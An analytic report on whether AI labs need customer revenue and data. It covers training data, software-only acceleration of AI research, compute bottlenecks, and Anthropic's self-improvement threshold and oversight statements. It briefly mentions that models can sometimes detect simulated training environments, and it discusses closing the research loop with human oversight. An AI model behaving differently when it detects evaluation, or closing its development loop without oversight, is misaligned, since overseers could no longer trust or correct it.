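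Cursor uses its customers' data to compete with the labs. It built Composer on an open-source model and then specialised it on real use, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost per coding task of $0.44 with Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Live use is only part of the explanation, since much of Composer's training took place in simulation.

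Several labs can also use the same data, because one lab's use doesn't use it up. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) calls such data nonrival. A hospital could sell the same records to every lab, giving none an advantage over the others. Reed expects organisations with such data to have much more bargaining power than they now realise.

### What could replace customers

A lab's own staff are its nearest substitute for customers. They are demanding users of coding tools, and they can work with models that nobody outside has seen. A lab also employs lawyers, accountants and recruiters, but only as many as one company needs, and it doesn't run hospital wards or factories or process insurance claims.

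Labs can also buy practice environments. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that makes them, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single observed failure in a frontier model. At $10,000 a week, $1 billion would pay for 100,000 environments. That $1 billion is about 4% of what Anthropic spends on research compute in a year, so cost is not the main obstacle. Someone first has to observe the failure, and the environment's maker has to know what success looks like.

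Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, works best when software can check it, as it can with mathematical proofs and code. But even in coding, automatic checks miss many problems. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Simulated environments have a further weakness, since a model can sometimes detect that it is in one.

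Reed's main objection is that most work leaves no usable record. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, has the actual code, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Algorithms that learn more from each example don't help when there are no examples to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the opposing view, that data won't become a bottleneck because most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

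Hired experts can fill part of this gap. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to do and explain one piece of work, 10,000 records of such work cost $10 million. Doing the same for 1,000 kinds of task would cost $10 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spends on research compute in a year. So Reed's case is weak for work that an expert can do alone at a desk.

The case for learning from customers' use is stronger where success depends on how other people react. Reed argues that customers' preferences don't exist as data until customers act on them, so no simulation can supply them. An expert can write a good sales plan, for example, but only buyers' responses can show whether it works.

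Such results also take time to arrive. Cursor could complete more than 1,700 five-hour training cycles in a year, but if a sales plan takes six months to succeed or fail, a lab gets only two rounds of feedback in that time. Even if the lab tries thousands of plans at once, each round still takes six months.

### Where a lab without customers would fall behind

| Field | How the lab could judge results | Likely effect of losing all customers |
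|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking software | Almost none |
| AI research and clearly specified software | Tests, experiments and its own staff | Small |
| Software for other people | Tests, but only users know whether it is useful | Moderate, mostly in judging what users want |
| Legal, financial or medical work on paper | Hired experts | Moderate at first, smaller with enough spending |
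| Running projects inside other organisations | Other people's reactions, months later | Large |

The effects in the table are judgements, not measurements. Anthropic's history supports the judgement about coding. Claude Code grew rapidly in mid-2025 using models that Anthropic had trained before it could use consumers' chats by default. OpenAI has far more chats and ratings to learn from, yet Anthropic overtook it in sales in 2026. This comparison is weak evidence because the two companies differ in many other ways.

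In the last field, a lab would fall behind without outside organisations, but it might not need many. A hundred firms that each shared 100 records of a new task would supply the 10,000 records in the earlier example. They would have to let the lab see their work, which many large firms now refuse to do, but they wouldn't have to be paying customers. The lab could pay them instead, or buy a company and use it as a testing ground. The need for feedback therefore ties a lab to a modest number of cooperative organisations, and only weakly to broad adoption or large sales.

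The need to learn from customers is weakest for a lab that wants its systems to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in fields where software can check the work, such as programming and mathematics, and to be slower in messier fields. A lab could make a lot of progress in those first fields without customers. It would need access to other people's workplaces once it wanted the same systems to run a hospital or a bank.

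## Whether research could speed up without new money

A lab that mainly wants its systems to do AI research needs few customers to learn from, and it might also need few to pay its bills. Its systems could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips do more research, leading to still better algorithms. Progress would then accelerate on a roughly fixed stock of compute. This software-only acceleration is the strongest case against the funding argument, because a lab's costs could stop growing while its research sped up.

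### When software speeds itself up

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, published *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Their answer depends mostly on one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. Software can accelerate on fixed compute if

$$r>1$$

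Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research. When the lab doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can do twice as much research. If each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, because the easy ideas have been used up, each doubling takes longer than the last.

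Cunningham and colleagues write the same number as a ratio of elasticities:

$$r=\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}$$

The numerator of *r* is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort, *R*, rises by 1%. The denominator is larger when past progress makes further progress harder. While progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 1, the borderline. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett similarly think, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that a runaway acceleration in software would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input.

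Even if the condition is met, a lab might still need more money, because the acceleration could be too slow to make up for the missing chips. The next table shows how many months a lab with no new chips would need to double its software's efficiency ten times. By the capability equation given earlier, ten doublings add 45 ECI points, about three years of recent progress. If efficiency triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months. The other columns assume that automation makes research faster from the start.

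| Value of *r* | Starting at today's pace | Starting twice as fast | Starting four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 186 | 93 | 47 |
| 1 | 76 | 38 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

At *r* = 1.2 the condition holds, but a lab starting at today's pace would take four years to make three years' worth of progress. It would progress faster if it kept buying chips. Without more compute, methods would have to improve tenfold a year instead of threefold to keep up the recent gain of 15 points a year. So software improvements could replace new money only if *r* were well above 1 or automation at least doubled the starting pace.

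### How strong the loop is today

People still do much of the research at the labs, so extra capability raises research effort by less than it would with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by splitting the condition into three parts:

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The middle part is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point, and the last part is the slope of 6.5 from the capability equation. With *r* at 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

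Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual speedup per point from the 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies could not show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The researchers conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", and they believe 9% is too high because the engineers probably overstated their gains. They also expect the figure to be rising.

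The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year, an estimate from 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 2.5-fold for the largest training runs to tenfold for everything a lab does. In the same formula, 2.5-fold raises the threshold to 18% and tenfold lowers it to 7%, at which the loop would already sustain itself. But tenfold doesn't fit the ECI well. Together with the growth in chips, it would have added about 23 points a year, while the measured pace was 14 or 15.

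Anthropic's staff have more recently reported larger gains. In METR's informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. A 12-fold gain would average 15% a point if the internal model were 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it and the internal model is presumably better, so the average would be below the threshold even with a 12-fold gain. The latest points may be worth more than the average.

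A loop below the threshold still increases the return on a lab's spending. At 9% a point, the three parts multiply to 0.56. If that held, growth in research effort from new staff or chips would eventually speed up algorithms about 2.3 times as much as it would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56)). With a twofold gain from AI instead of a fourfold one, the multiplier would be 1.4. On these numbers, AI research assistants give a lab more reason to keep spending.

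### Experiments need chips

The table of doubling times assumes that a lab can turn research effort into better algorithms without more experiments. Erdil and Barnett think this is probably wrong, because researchers have to test their ideas and testing takes compute. They point out that, of the fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year.

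How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *θ*, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. If research depends equally on AI researchers, *N*, and experimental compute, *E*, at the start, a standard formula for research output is

$$R=\left(\tfrac12 N^{\,1-1/\theta}+\tfrac12 E^{\,1-1/\theta}\right)^{1/(1-1/\theta)}$$

When *θ* is 1, this becomes the square root of *N* times *E*. The table shows the factor by which research output rises if a lab multiplies its AI researchers without buying more compute for experiments.

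| AI researchers | *θ* = 0.7 | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 times as many | 3.7 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.5 | 32 | 166 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | No limit | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between workers and machines in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, and money would then be the limit again. A lab that had already multiplied its AI researchers by 100 would gain only 8% more output by doubling their number, but 82% by doubling its experimental compute.

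Nobody knows the value for AI research. Erdil and Barnett concede they have no good estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one direct attempt to measure it as inconclusive. Factories may also be a poor guide. Even a skilled machinist needs a machine, but a better researcher can choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that better programming tools had already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration, but METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the Indian Express quotes it as seeing no evidence of "significant bottlenecks" to further progress. But Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout, so its experience can't show what would have happened with a fixed amount of compute.

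A related objection is that new algorithms may work well only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* (the quality of the methods) and *T* (training compute), multiplied by *T*. Better methods then help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which only more compute helps. Researchers did find that past improvements worked better at large scale, but Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that labs had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs while their compute was growing every year. If it stopped growing, they might find some.

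The gains from AI could also run out. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%, and even cutting it to zero would reduce the total by only 50%. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends when the possible improvements are used up.

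### How fast the loop can turn

Even a strong loop can grow only as fast as its delay allows, as in the earlier example from Burtsev. In symbols, if each improvement leads to *ℛ* times as much further improvement after *τ* years, the limit on the growth rate is

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

a year. With *ℛ* at 2 and Burtsev's assumed delay of six months, that is fourfold growth a year.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic would lengthen this delay by waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. He also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. If the wait extends a six-month cycle by its full length, 14 days would lower the limit from fourfold to 3.6-fold a year, 60 days to 2.8-fold, and 90 days to 2.5-fold.

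The wait would matter more if cycles got shorter. METR learned of three internal Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each model helped build the next, the cycle may be closer to six weeks, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it by a third. *Tech Trenches*, a sceptical commentary, objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

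Money can shorten the delay, since a lab with more chips can finish a training run of a given size sooner. Burtsev accepts that compute can help the loop amplify itself when it shortens the cycle or helps AI-generated research get through testing. Buildings and power can also hold back a lab whose methods are improving quickly. In one of his illustrations, superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI, and physical compute grows about 28% a year. A lab that reaches human-level AI with twice the compute it needs then runs short on the way to superintelligence, while a lab with eight times what it needs never does.

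### If AI can replace researchers, who else can it replace?

Erdil and Barnett have a further argument that would restore the tie between research and sales even if software could speed itself up:

1. Fully automating research takes much more than reasoning. A researcher also has to run long projects, work with other people, use many kinds of software and often handle equipment.
2. An AI system with all of those abilities could do most other jobs too.
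3. Other jobs are worth far more in total than research jobs.
4. A lab with such a system would therefore sell it widely, and would probably have sold weaker versions to replace more routine work before then.

On this view, a lab won't fully automate research while it still has few customers. As evidence that research takes more than abstract reasoning, proponents of this view judged that only six of 14 tasks performed by medical scientists could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found the same pattern.

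Medical science is harder to automate than AI research, though. AI researchers don't handle toxic samples or dissect tissue. Most of their work happens on a computer, and they can often measure the result within days. In this kind of work, Cunningham and colleagues' "narrow" capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. That possibility is the most direct reply to the claim that a system able to do AI research could do most other jobs.

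The argument also concerns full automation, but research can speed up considerably before then. METR found that people remained in control of Anthropic's research while its pace roughly doubled. Burtsev counts a research loop as nearly closed if people stay involved but test and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. A lab might therefore gain years of progress without having a system that could take over the work of an ordinary office.

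Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about what AI will be able to do, sales may come later. Cunningham and colleagues note that slow diffusion or regulation can keep AI from doing work it is capable of. An insurance company won't replace its claims staff the month an AI system becomes able to do their jobs. Amodei guessed that the lag would be one to five years. Erdil and Barnett give good reason to think that a lab with automated researchers would have something valuable to sell, but they don't show that customers would pay in time to fund the research.

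In 2026, AI research sped up at Anthropic while most firms in the Census survey still reported no use of AI, which counts somewhat against Erdil and Barnett's view. But they could reply that nobody has fully automated research yet, and that coding agents, which accounted for much of the speedup, were also Anthropic's best-selling product.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has told investors that it expects a loop of this kind to speed up its research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or anticipates an acceleration equivalent to doubling its reference pace.

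Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but that none of its current models had passed it. Three days later METR published its estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. On 9 November, Anthropic said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment declaring the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

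*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the statements in the technical report and the prospectus don't conflict, because the report covers one model and the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic based its determination on a forecast, and the measured speed-up is just short of a doubling. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

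The pace of research could also double even if the loop can't sustain itself. The threshold measures speed, which is a poor guide in Burtsev's model because heavy spending can also make progress fast, and a loop that has only just become self-sustaining looks like ordinary acceleration at first. Anthropic has admitted to a similar difficulty, telling investors that it had failed to foresee significant accelerations in its own development and might fail again, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

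In the same filing, the company said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Mowshowitz reads closing the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the company evidently plans to close it with people still involved. Their reviews would still add some delay to every cycle.

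### Six months, a year or three years

Whether a lab needs revenue from customers depends on when an acceleration starts and how long it lasts. Suppose a lab has enough money to cover two years of costs without customers, which is roughly Anthropic's position after its listing. Suppose it also finds no new investors, and its costs stay fixed because its compute does. If the acceleration ends *T* months from now, and *T* is more than 24, customers have to pay a share of 1 − 24/*T* of the lab's costs over those *T* months.

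| Acceleration lasts | Starts now | Starts in one year | Starts in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 36 months | 33% | 50% | 60% |

New sales would not contribute to a six- or 12-month acceleration in research that starts within a year. Chip orders take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so the lab would already have ordered the chips it needed. If customers took a year to adopt the better models, their money would also come too late. Past sales would still matter, because without them the lab probably would not have had the cash or the chips.

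A lab's cash would run out before a 36-month acceleration ended, so it would need more money coming in. But it would not necessarily need many new customers. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would cover about half its costs once suppliers delivered the compute under its five largest contracts. That would be enough in every case in the table except a three-year acceleration that starts in two years. Slow adoption would stop the research only if existing customers also left, for example because a rival had a better product.

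OpenAI has much less room, with cash for about eight months by the earlier estimate. If it began a 12-month acceleration immediately, customers would need to cover a third of its costs over that period.

These cases all assume that research can accelerate without more compute. If experiments needed compute to grow 3.8-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, research compute alone would cost Anthropic about $26 billion in the first year, $99 billion in the second and $375 billion in the third. Its $237 billion in cash would run out about four months into the third year, even if it spent nothing on staff or on serving customers. The six- and 12-month cases would still hold, but a three-year acceleration would need far more revenue or new capital.

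In Burtsev's model, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in about five months with strong feedback, a little under three years with moderate feedback, and about 12 years with weak feedback. He chose the inputs to illustrate different outcomes, not to make forecasts. Only the five-month case fits easily inside a two-year runway. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates are closer to the weak-feedback case, which would leave a lab dependent on customers or investors for many years.

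A lab whose research was accelerating quickly might also want more money than before. Cunningham and colleagues expect self-sustaining progress to raise the return on extra compute and data, which would attract more investment. A lab that could show investors such progress would probably find it easy to raise money for more chips, even if its customers had barely begun to use its earlier models.
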